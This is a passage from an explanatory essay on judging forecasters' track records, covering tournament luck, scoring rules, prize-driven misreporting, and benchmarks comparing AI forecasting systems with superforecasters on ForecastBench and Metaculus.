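Real contests are noisy too. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives results from quarterly comparisons of AI systems with professional human forecasters. The AI systems trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, which was statistically significant, and by 8.9 points in the fourth, which wasn't. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the two results don't conflict. If the quarters are independent, combining them gives a gap of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 17.

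### Why the best forecaster may not win a tournament

Luck matters even more when many people compete. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. On each question, each contestant forecast the true probability plus or minus their typical error, at random. These errors ranged evenly from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

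In this model, the more accurate forecaster usually won a one-on-one comparison. A perfect forecaster beat one with an error of 10 points 87% of the time, and a forecaster with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But the most accurate contestants never won the tournament, and the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate of the 300.

The case where every true chance is 50% shows why. Over 100 questions, Gail's total squared error is exactly 25, whatever the outcomes. A contestant with an error of 15 points expects a total of 27.25, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If luck lowers her total by three standard deviations, to 22.75, she beats Gail. Such luck is rare for one person, but around 100 contestants have errors between 10 and 20 points, and each has a separate chance of being lucky. The best contestants all make nearly the same forecasts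 and get nearly the same score, so together they have little more chance of winning than one person. Aldous expects a winning total of about 23.

A very bad forecaster is still unlikely to win. If her error is 30 points, her expected total is 34, and she would have to score more than three and a half standard deviations below that to reach 23. Winning is therefore good evidence that a contestant isn't among the worst, but poor evidence that she is the best.

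The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous set the errors between 15 and 45 points, the better contestants were more likely to win, although the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect. Van der Eng (2025), in *Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that the effect is stronger when the true chances are near 50% and weaker when they are near 0% or 100%. Other scoring rules didn't remove the effect, though the logarithmic score was one of the better ones.

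Aldous considers the assumption of independent errors more serious. Real contestants read the same news, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and fewer of them differ from the leaders through independent luck. Another assumption is that everyone reports honestly, although someone who only wants to win would do better to misreport.

### Evidence that skill persists

A second season can show whether the first season's leaders were just lucky. If they were, they should be no better than average the next time. The Good Judgment Project ran such a test when it chose its superforecasters. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project started with thousands of forecasters, asked more than 100 questions over about nine months and picked the top 2%. In work that Aldous quotes, the project's researchers report that the superforecasters stayed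 highly accurate for two more years, on hundreds of questions, and did not fall back towards the average. But the project also put them into elite teams, so some of their later accuracy may have come from their teammates.

Correlations across a whole field of forecasters don't depend on how the leaders were treated. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants on 199 events over two years, and found that some people were consistently more accurate than others. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* gives the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next as 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the project's three pairs of seasons. With a correlation of 0.70, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average in one season to be 1.4 above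 average in the next, a loss of about 30% of their advantage.

These correlations partly measure diligence, because the study multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered. Someone who answers most questions every year will look more consistent as a result. Past accuracy was also a weak predictor of how well a single forecast did against the crowd, with a correlation of 0.13.

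Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found lower correlations in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), which used data from a later two-season US government tournament. They split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared people's accuracy on the two halves.

| | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions available | 188 | 398 |
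| Questions answered by the average person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between halves, depending on the measure | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The difference between the seasons is about what one would expect from the number of questions each person answered. If skill stays constant and the questions are of the same kind, then lengthening both records by a factor of $k$ changes a correlation of $r$ to

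$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} .$$

In the second season, people answered about 27 questions in each half, and on one measure their scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.60. With records six times as long, or about 165 answers each, the correlation would be 0.90.

A real field includes some very poor forecasters, and it doesn't take many questions to tell them from the good ones. That is why 165 questions can be enough here, when Gail and Helen needed 784. The correlation across such a field can be 0.90 even if the order of the top ten is nearly random.

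*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* also measures how a record becomes more useful as more questions resolve. In the first season, once 20 questions had resolved, people's past performance predicted their later accuracy better than tests of intelligence and thinking style did. But until about 40 had resolved, the most useful part of the record was how many forecasts someone had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. After 80 questions, the best model, which also used the test results and demographics, explained 57% of the variation between forecasters. The paid workers' records took longer to become useful. The same kind of model explained 35% of the variation between them after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

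### Quicker indicators

Testers who can't wait for forecasting questions to resolve can use reasoning tasks to estimate skill sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a proficiency test that combines short reasoning tasks with some real forecasting questions. One task checks whether people wrongly prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used data from that project to measure how well the reasoning tasks alone predict forecasting accuracy. Among 170 people who each forecast 15 quantities, those with higher average task scores tended to make smaller forecasting errors, with a correlation of −0.70. In a second group of 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about −0.67. All the tasks take 103 minutes, but a 17-minute selection still gave a correlation of −0.61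 in the first group.

These correlations are almost as high as those between two seasons of the Good Judgment Project, but they may not carry over to other subjects, because Merkle and colleagues asked people to extend data series, which resembles some of the reasoning tasks. Among the volunteers in the geopolitical tournament, intelligence test scores correlated only about 0.2 with accuracy. Their forecasting records were short, but correcting for the resulting noise would still leave the correlation below 0.3. The tasks are also better at telling weak forecasters from average ones than at identifying the best.

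Even a weak indicator can help when there is no other evidence of skill. In the first season of that tournament, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.271 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The score fell to 0.239 with more weight on people whose tests and other personal details suggested skill, and to 0.238 with weights based on past accuracy instead. In the second season, past accuracy helped about twice as much as the tests.

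Another approach is to score each forecast against the crowd's forecast before the outcome is known. In the simplest version that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, the score is the squared distance between the two. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also look for skilled people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. Closeness to the crowd can indicate skill because crowds are usually fairly accurate. But scoring this way penalises someone who knows something the crowd doesn't, and anyone who can see the crowd's forecast can get a perfect score by copying it. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, aim to identify skilled forecasters sooner with a different scoring method.

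FutureSearch reports that AI forecasters whose forecasts are more consistent with one another also tend to be more accurate, so an evaluator can rank them by consistency before any question resolves. This is reliable only if the forecasters aren't optimized for consistency, because a system that gave 50% for every yes/no question would be perfectly consistent.

### Shared questions and correlated questions

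Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of the luck, because a surprising outcome worsens both their scores. With Aldous's mix of true chances, from 5% to 95%, about 525 shared questions are enough to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one whose error is 10 points with 80% power. If the two answer different questions drawn from the same mix, each needs about 5,900, since one may get more surprises than the other. A tester should therefore calculate the difference in scores on each question and then average the differences, as the calculation for Gail and Helen did.

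Correlation between questions has the opposite effect. Ten questions about whether inflation will exceed 3% in each of the next ten months may all depend on one oil shock. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.02, 100 questions are worth 34 and 1,000 are worth 48. The number never reaches 50, however many questions the tester adds. Usually the correlation is concentrated in groups. If 100 questions fall into ten unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group, they are worth about 27.

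The correlation that matters is between the score differences, and it can be zero even when the outcomes are strongly correlated. Suppose all 100 questions depend on a single event with a 50% chance, so they all resolve yes or all resolve no. Helen picks her direction at random each time, so she still leans the right way on about half of them, and her chance of beating Gail stays at 16%. Ida, who says 60% every time, is just as far from the true probability as Helen on each question. But she beats Gail on all 100 questions if the event happens and loses on all 100 if it doesn't, so her chance of winning is 50%.

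Ida's kind of error is common. Someone who is optimistic about the economy, or expects new technology to arrive quickly, will lean the same way on many related questions. A good year for the economy can make the economic optimist look skilled on dozens of questions at once. The simplest remedy is to average the score differences within each group of related questions and count each group as one observation. Adding questions about new topics and years helps more than adding questions about those already covered.

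### Watching a record grow

Testers often check a record as it grows and want to stop once the answer is clear, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for this. A tester who runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes practically certain.

A tester can check a likelihood ratio after every question. The ratio of Gail's likelihood to Helen's is multiplied by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, each time Helen leans the wrong way, and by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, each time she leans the right way. One wrong lean and one right lean together raise the ratio by about 4%, so it grows slowly but exponentially. After 100 questions it is typically about 7.7, though a third of the time it will be below 1 or above 58. It typically reaches 20 after about 150 questions and 3,500 after 400.

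This appears to need far fewer than the 784 questions in the power calculation because it addresses an easier question. A ratio of 20 would satisfy the tournament rule described earlier, but it is evidence only against Helen's exact probabilities, and she could still be more accurate than Gail. Suppose the outcome Helen favours happens 57% of the time. Her forecasts are then off by 3 percentage points and Gail's by 7, yet the ratio has about a 30% chance of reaching 20 in Gail's favour at some point.

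To test which of them is more accurate, the tester can bet on the scores. He starts with $1 and after each question multiplies his money by

$$1+(\text{Helen's squared error}-\text{Gail's squared error}) .$$

If Helen's expected error is never higher than Gail's, this bet can't make money on average, and he has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the 5% limit holds however often he checks the results and whenever he decides to stop.

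In the original example, where Helen leans the right way half the time, each question multiplies the bettor's money by 1.11 or 0.91, so one of each gives a gain of 1%. He has a 50% chance of reaching $20 within about 460 questions and an 80% chance within about 870. With the number of questions fixed in advance, a test of whether Gail is better would need about 620 for the same 80% chance. Checking continuously can therefore require about 40% more questions, but it often gives an answer sooner.

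Related questions can break these guarantees if forecasters answer them all before any resolves. Suppose Gail's 50% is correct and Ida says 60% on 17 questions that depend on the same event. If the event happens, Ida's likelihood is $1.2^{17}$, or 22, times Gail's. She has a 50% chance of passing the threshold of 20, although the test is supposed to limit that chance to at most 5%. With the betting test, the tester can avoid this problem by averaging the score differences in each group of related questions and placing one bet on the average.

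## How prizes and selection distort track records

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. In most contests she wants a prize, which goes only to the top few. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster title and the $1 million Netflix offered to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings.

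### When only first place pays

Suppose Joan and Kim each give a probability for one event, and both think the chance is 60%. Whoever has the smaller squared error wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Joan says | Her expected Brier score | Her chance of winning if Kim says 60% | Her chance of winning if Kim says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 60% | 40% |
| 100% | 0.40 | 60% | 50% |

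Saying 100% makes Joan's expected score much worse but raises her chance of beating an honest Kim from 50% to 60%. A forecast of 61% would do just as well against an honest Kim, but Kim could reply with 62%. Nobody can go higher than 100%, so 100% is Joan's best report whatever Kim says. If Kim reasons the same way, they both say 100%, and the organiser can't tell that either had doubts.

Forecasters do choose entries to improve their chances of placing highly. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

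Adding questions to a tournament doesn't always make honest forecasting the best way to win. A commenter from Metaculus, replying to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, thought that more than 20 questions would probably be enough to make extreme forecasts pointless. But in Aldous's tournament with 300 contestants and 100 coin-toss questions, the winning total is about 23 (lower is better), and a contestant who honestly answers 50% every time always totals 25. If she instead answers 64% or 36% at random on each question, her expected total rises to 27, but she gets below 23 by luck about once in 400 tournaments. That is close to an average contestant's chance of winning, whereas honesty gives her almost no chance.

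A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that she can improve her chance of winning by moving her forecasts towards her rivals', however many questions there are. Suppose each of 32 questions has a true chance of 30% or 70%. Only she knows which, and her rivals say 50% every time. If she is honest, she loses when the less likely outcome happens on 13 or more questions, which has a 13% chance. If she says 40% and 60% instead, she loses only when it happens on 15 or more, which has a 3% chance. Her expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.21 to 0.22, but her score varies less.

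Monroe and colleagues also found a case where honest reporting is nearly the best strategy. If two rivals each think they have a reasonable chance of winning and are unsure what the other will report, any small improvement in score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so maximising the score nearly maximises the chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues expect the incentive to exaggerate to return with three or more good forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard during the contest, so that contestants don't know when they are far ahead or behind.

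### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule that picks the winner without randomness cannot always make a forecaster's honest belief strictly her best report. Once the other forecasts are fixed, her report determines only which combinations of outcomes make her win. There are finitely many combinations but infinitely many percentages she could report, so different reports must sometimes give her the same chance of winning.

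Their solution is to run a small lottery on each question:

1. All $n$ contestants submit their forecasts before the answer is known.
2. When the question resolves, the organiser calculates each contestant's squared error.
3. The organiser gives each contestant a chance of winning the draw, equal to
$$\frac1n\Big[1+\big(\text{average squared error of the others}-\text{her squared error}\big)\Big].$$
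4. After the last forecast is in, the organiser draws one winner for each question, using those chances.
5. The contestant who has won the most draws gets the prize, and a further draw settles ties.

Suppose Joan, Kim and Lena give an event probabilities of 60%, 80% and 30%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49, so their chances of winning the draw are 37%, 43% and 20%. The chances always add up to 100%, because a better forecast raises one contestant's chance by as much as it lowers the others' combined.

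Joan's report affects her chance of winning the draw only through her own squared error, so she has the best chance if she reports her true probability, which minimises her expected Brier score. In the two-player contest, she has a 50% chance if she and Kim both say 60%. If Joan believes 60% but says 100%, her expected squared error is 0.40 and Kim's is 0.24, so her expected chance falls to ½ × (1 + 0.24 − 0.40), or 42%. With several independent questions, winning another draw can only help her, so she should report honestly on each.

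The subtraction is essential because honesty would no longer be best if the organiser instead divided each contestant's score (1 minus the squared error) by the total of all the scores. Witkowski and colleagues show that if two contestants both believe an event is 90% likely, one could raise her chance of winning from 50% to 50.9% by reporting 80%.

The lottery eventually picks the best forecaster if the questions are independent and there are enough of them, but it needs far more questions than an ordinary contest. Against Helen, whose forecasts are always 10 points off, Gail wins each draw with a probability of only 50.5%. She needs about 7,100 questions to have an 80% chance of winning more draws than Helen. If the forecaster with the better total score won, about 70 questions would be enough, provided both forecast honestly. The draws are even less informative in a large field, because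 a perfect forecaster among $n$ has at most a $2/n$ chance of winning any one draw, however badly the others do.

Related questions also undermine the incentive to be honest. Suppose two contestants believe there is an 80% chance that every question on a long list will resolve yes and a 20% chance that every one will resolve no. If both say 80%, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one says 100% throughout while the other still says 80%, and the answers are yes, she wins each draw with probability 52% and is almost certain to finish ahead over enough draws, so her chance of the prize is close to 80%. The organiser can prevent this by drawing one question at random and giving the prize to the winner of its lottery. Honesty is then best even if the questions are related, but none of the $n$ contestants can have more than a $2/n$ chance of the prize.

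Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used the lottery, and think its randomness is one reason. They propose scoring each contestant against the average forecast of her most accurate rivals, typically the top 5%, instead of against the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% is compared with a number like 4%, not with 100%. These scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than squared error did, when tested on 50 questions that 1,683 people answered in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. But they prove that honesty is best only when the comparison is with the true probability, which the organiser doesn't know. Like scoring against the crowd, their method also penalises a contestant who knows something that the others don't.

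### People who called the big one

Judges often look up a forecaster only after she has been spectacularly right. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who uses all the available information seldom predicts one, while someone who overreacts to a single striking clue predicts them often and is sometimes right.

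An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose product sales follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 2.3% of products have sales above 2, and these count as hits. Each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true sales figure plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster predicts half the clue's value, which is the best estimate, while the overreacting forecaster predicts its full value.

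| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| How often she predicts a hit | 0.2% of products | 8% of products |
| Share of actual hits she predicts | 6% | 64% |
| Share of her predicted hits that happen | 61% | 18% |

If the two types are equally common, someone who predicted a particular hit is ten times as likely to be the overreacting type as the other type. A judge who sees only the successful prediction will usually pick the worse forecaster. The last row shows how many of that forecaster's other predicted hits failed, which the judge doesn't see.

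Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. In the experiments, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that the survey analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a jeans producer told him he couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

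These two cases don't establish how strong the effect is in general. Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. That is too strong for a forecaster who rarely makes bold predictions, since most of the careful forecaster's predicted hits in the invented example come true. A judge should therefore ask for every extreme prediction a forecaster has made, including the failures, and score them along with her ordinary forecasts.

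### Scoring only the disasters

The same problem arises when people review forecasts only after a disaster, as newspapers tend to do after a financial crash. Suppose 5 of 100 quarters are recessions. An informed forecaster gives a 30% chance of recession for ten of the quarters and a 2% chance for the other 90. Three of the ten are recessions, as are two of the 90.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 100 quarters | Brier score, the 5 recessions |
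|---|---|---|
| Informed: 30% or 2% | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Always 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Always 90% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always predicts a recession scores by far the best when only the recessions are judged, despite being by far the worst over the whole period. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a skilled forecaster who expects to be judged this way has to choose between being honest and scoring well. The Brier score stops being proper when the judge selects cases by their outcome. If the judge keeps only the cases where the event happened, the squared error for a forecast of $q$ is $(1-q)^2$, which is lowest at 100% whatever the true chance was.

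A judge who cares mainly about recessions can still select cases, as long as she uses only what people knew beforehand. For instance, she could score every quarter that followed a sharp rise in interest rates, whether or not a recession came.

### Other ways to improve a record

Forecasters can also improve their records without any special knowledge by choosing the questions, the entries or the wording, or by affecting the outcomes.

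| Method | Sign that reveals it | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering only easy questions | The crowd scores much better on her questions than on the ones she skipped | Make all questions compulsory, or score skipped ones with the crowd's forecast |
| Entering many times and publishing the best entry | The record appears only after the outcomes are known, or related accounts have very different records | Allow one entry per person, registered before the first question resolves |
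| Vague wording | Two readers disagree about whether the forecast came true | Require a number, a deadline and a named source for the answer |
| Influencing the outcome | People who can affect the outcome react to the forecast | Keep forecasts sealed until the outcome is known |

**Easy questions.** Suppose a forecaster answers the 40 easiest of 100 questions and scores 0.05, the same as the crowd. The crowd scores 0.20 on the other 60. Her published average of 0.05 looks far better than the crowd's 0.14, but if the organiser fills in the crowd's forecasts on the questions she skipped, her average is also 0.14. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* recommends filling in the crowd's median, but notes that this doesn't reward being the first to answer a question. A points system that rewards volume can be exploited by copying the crowd. On Metaculus in 2020, according to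 the same post, someone who copied the median on every question could have reached the top 100 within a few months.

**Many entries.** Over 100 coin-toss questions, a single entry like Helen's has about a 14% chance of strictly beating Gail's. If Helen secretly submits 20 such entries, the chance that at least one beats Gail's is about 95%. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed two entries per person, and leaderboards for AI systems can have the same problem on a larger scale. Registering forecasts in advance also keeps disappointing results on the record. In the Forecasting Collaborative, 86 teams of social scientists registered monthly forecasts of social trends, such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, for a year ahead. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple baselines. If the teams had been free to choose afterwards which forecasts to publish, they could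 have looked much more accurate.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. Someone who says that a recession might happen can claim to have predicted it if it comes, or to have meant a low probability if it doesn't. Before the outcome is known, a judge can ask several readers what probability they think a published forecast of this kind expresses. If their answers run from 20% to 80%, the forecast is too vague to count for or against the forecaster.

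**Influencing the outcome.** Suppose a well-known analyst publishes a probability $q$ that a bank will fail, and depositors react so that the true chance becomes $0.2+0.6q$. The only forecast that matches the chance it creates is 50%. But her expected squared error is

$$0.20+0.20\,q(1-q),$$

which is 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.20 if she says either 0% or 100%. The Brier score therefore rewards her for pushing the bank towards safety or failure, because either makes the outcome easier to predict. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. If a 70% warning of an epidemic leads to a vaccination campaign that prevents it, the forecaster gets a bad score for a useful warning. Sealing the forecast would protect her record but make the warning useless. An organiser can instead leave such questions out of the scoring, or ask in advance for two forecasts, one for what will happen if the authorities act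 and one for if they don't, and score only the one whose condition comes true. Even then, the organiser has to make sure that the forecaster can't influence which condition that is.

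## Benchmarks that compare AI forecasters with people

In 2026 AI systems passed several tests that had previously distinguished the best human forecasters. They matched superforecasters on a benchmark, and one won an open tournament. Developers build these systems from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and add software that searches the news, splits a question into smaller ones and combines several forecasts. How much skill the results show depends on the baseline, the number of questions and the human forecasters used for comparison.

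### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. The other half are market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Entrants see each market question with its price, or the site's crowd forecast, as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due.

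The human scores are based on the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters in a single round in July 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from the public data and code, and found that 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions from that round had resolved by August 2026. The overall score is the plain average of the scores for the two types, so the 57 market questions together count as much as the 521 dataset questions.

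The AI systems answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. The leaderboard then converts this to an index on which higher is better:

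$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\Big(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted score}+C}\Big).$$

Here $C$ is the market's average Brier score over all market questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters' index was therefore 75.6. In April it had been 80.3, although none of their forecasts had changed. The pool had become harder, which raised $C$ by 37%, so index scores are comparable only if they come from the same day.

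### The parity finding of July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). So were entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi's system also became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries were ahead of them on a preliminary leaderboard for that type alone by July.

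A high p-value means the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable gap. On market questions, the superforecasters' and Cassi's scores differ by one point. With $C$ held fixed, Dominus's 95% intervals correspond to an index of about 73 to 80 for the superforecasters and 73 to 81 for Cassi.

The institute also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between those questions and today's becomes less reliable with time. It adds that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

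Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is a much sharper criticism. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human score stays fixed while AI systems improve every month. It also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Finally, it complains that many market questions, like the one about the warmest July, are really dataset questions.

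The teamwork objection is reasonable, but the median forecast of 39 people is already hard to beat. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is instead biased against AI, because it compares a single AI system with a crowd's median, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. Cassi's system combines several models, which weakens that complaint.

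The two-year gap could favour either side. Superforecasters with today's tools would probably do better than they did in 2024. But the adjustment measures everyone against market prices, and if those have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems face a harder standard than the superforecasters did. The different mix of questions seems to matter less. When Dominus reweighted the results to allow for how close the market prices were to 0% or 100%, the superforecasters' adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

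A new round with human forecasters would settle much of this. The institute planned one for the autumn of 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### What a system scores by repeating the price

Entrants see a market price, so a system could do fairly well on market questions just by repeating it. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the price in the prompt had a Brier score of 0.0843, while the price ten days later, when forecasts were due, had 0.0767. Repeating the older price therefore costs about 0.0076 on the adjusted scale and gives an index of

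$$100\times\big(1-\sqrt{0.0769+0.0076}\big)=70.9 .$$

Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than this.

| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best entry | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | about +0.02 | 68.1 |
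| The same models, without the price | about +0.16 | 51.5 |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which the institute ran its own basic models on the same questions twice, once without the price and once with it. Without the price, the models did little better than always answering 50%, which would earn an index of 50. With it, they improved in 29 of 30 runs, but they would still have done better by repeating the price unchanged. These models lack the search tools and other software of the leading entries, so the experiment doesn't show how much Cassi's system depends on the price.

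Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The test uses the market price on the due date, which is later than the price given in the prompt, so *The Copier Line* is wrong to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were given. An entrant who repeated the price in the prompt would also tend to lose this test. The later price is still a fair standard for systems that can look up the current price before they answer.

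Without the correction, 437 entries are significantly worse than the market. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about 2.5% of them, or two, would look significantly better by chance. Two entries do look significantly better, Cassi's (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' (p = 0.017). The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries, compares the $k$-th smallest of the 527 p-values with $0.05k/527$. The limits for the two smallest are about 0.0001 and 0.0002, so both results are far from significant after the correction.

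Dominus argues that these two results deserve attention even without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, whose reputation rests on earlier tournaments, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already leading the same leaderboard. If 90 independent entries had no advantage over the market, there would be a 30% chance that at least one reached a p-value of 0.004.

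### What resemblance to a price proves

Good Judgment also objects that the leading systems may be copying market prices. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Dominus reports that the forecasts of one anonymous entry among the top 30 were within half a percentage point of the due-date price on 67% of questions.

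Such figures are compatible with copying the market price, but don't prove it. On half the market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%. Suppose the price is 2% on half the questions and 98% on the rest. A forecaster who never sees the price, and picks random numbers between 0% and 10% for the unlikely events and between 90% and 100% for the likely ones, would have a correlation of 0.998 with it. Two well-informed forecasters will also agree on 1% for many events that almost certainly won't happen. The experiment that removed the price is better evidence that forecasts depended on it. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasoning.

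A system's forecasts can also be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose the price is typically 10 points away from the true chance, the system is typically 12 points away, and their errors are unrelated. Their expected squared errors are 0.0100 and 0.0144, but the average of the two forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.0061. For a user who can already see the price, the system's value therefore depends on how much adding its forecast improves on the price alone. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint from June 2026, examined this over 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that language models added almost nothing to the market price, while superforecasters added more. Its data end before Cassi's system took the lead.

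### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus compares AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters who answer the same questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus picked ten professionals for their past records on the site and gave them three days for each question. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots couldn't see them.

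The organisers also avoided choosing the bots by luck. They ranked 173 bots on 198 questions that the professionals didn't answer, formed a team from the top ten, and compared the two teams on 99 other questions. On each of these, the bots' score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}},$$

so a negative number means that the professionals did better.

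| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval was calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935. The spring result had a one-sided p-value of 0.247. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026, before either result was published, that Metaculus's professionals had always led "by a large margin".

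We can convert the scores back into probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals gave the combined outcomes of the 93 questions more than 100 million times the probability that the bots did. In the spring of 2026, they gave the combined outcomes of 99 questions about 3.4 times the probability. If the professionals are 1.25 points better on average, and scores vary as much as they did that spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

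The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, which would be unlikely if each side had an even chance on every question. But a team can win more questions and still be less accurate. If an event has a 90% chance, a team that says 95% beats a team that says 90% nine times out of ten, yet has a worse expected score because it loses more on the tenth than it gains on the other nine. Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

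Individual bots are still behind the best individual professionals. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer. Larger teams of bots don't always do better. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots. In the spring, the bots lost to the professionals on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and beat them on numerical ones, but there were only 27 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the difference.

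### The Metaculus Cup

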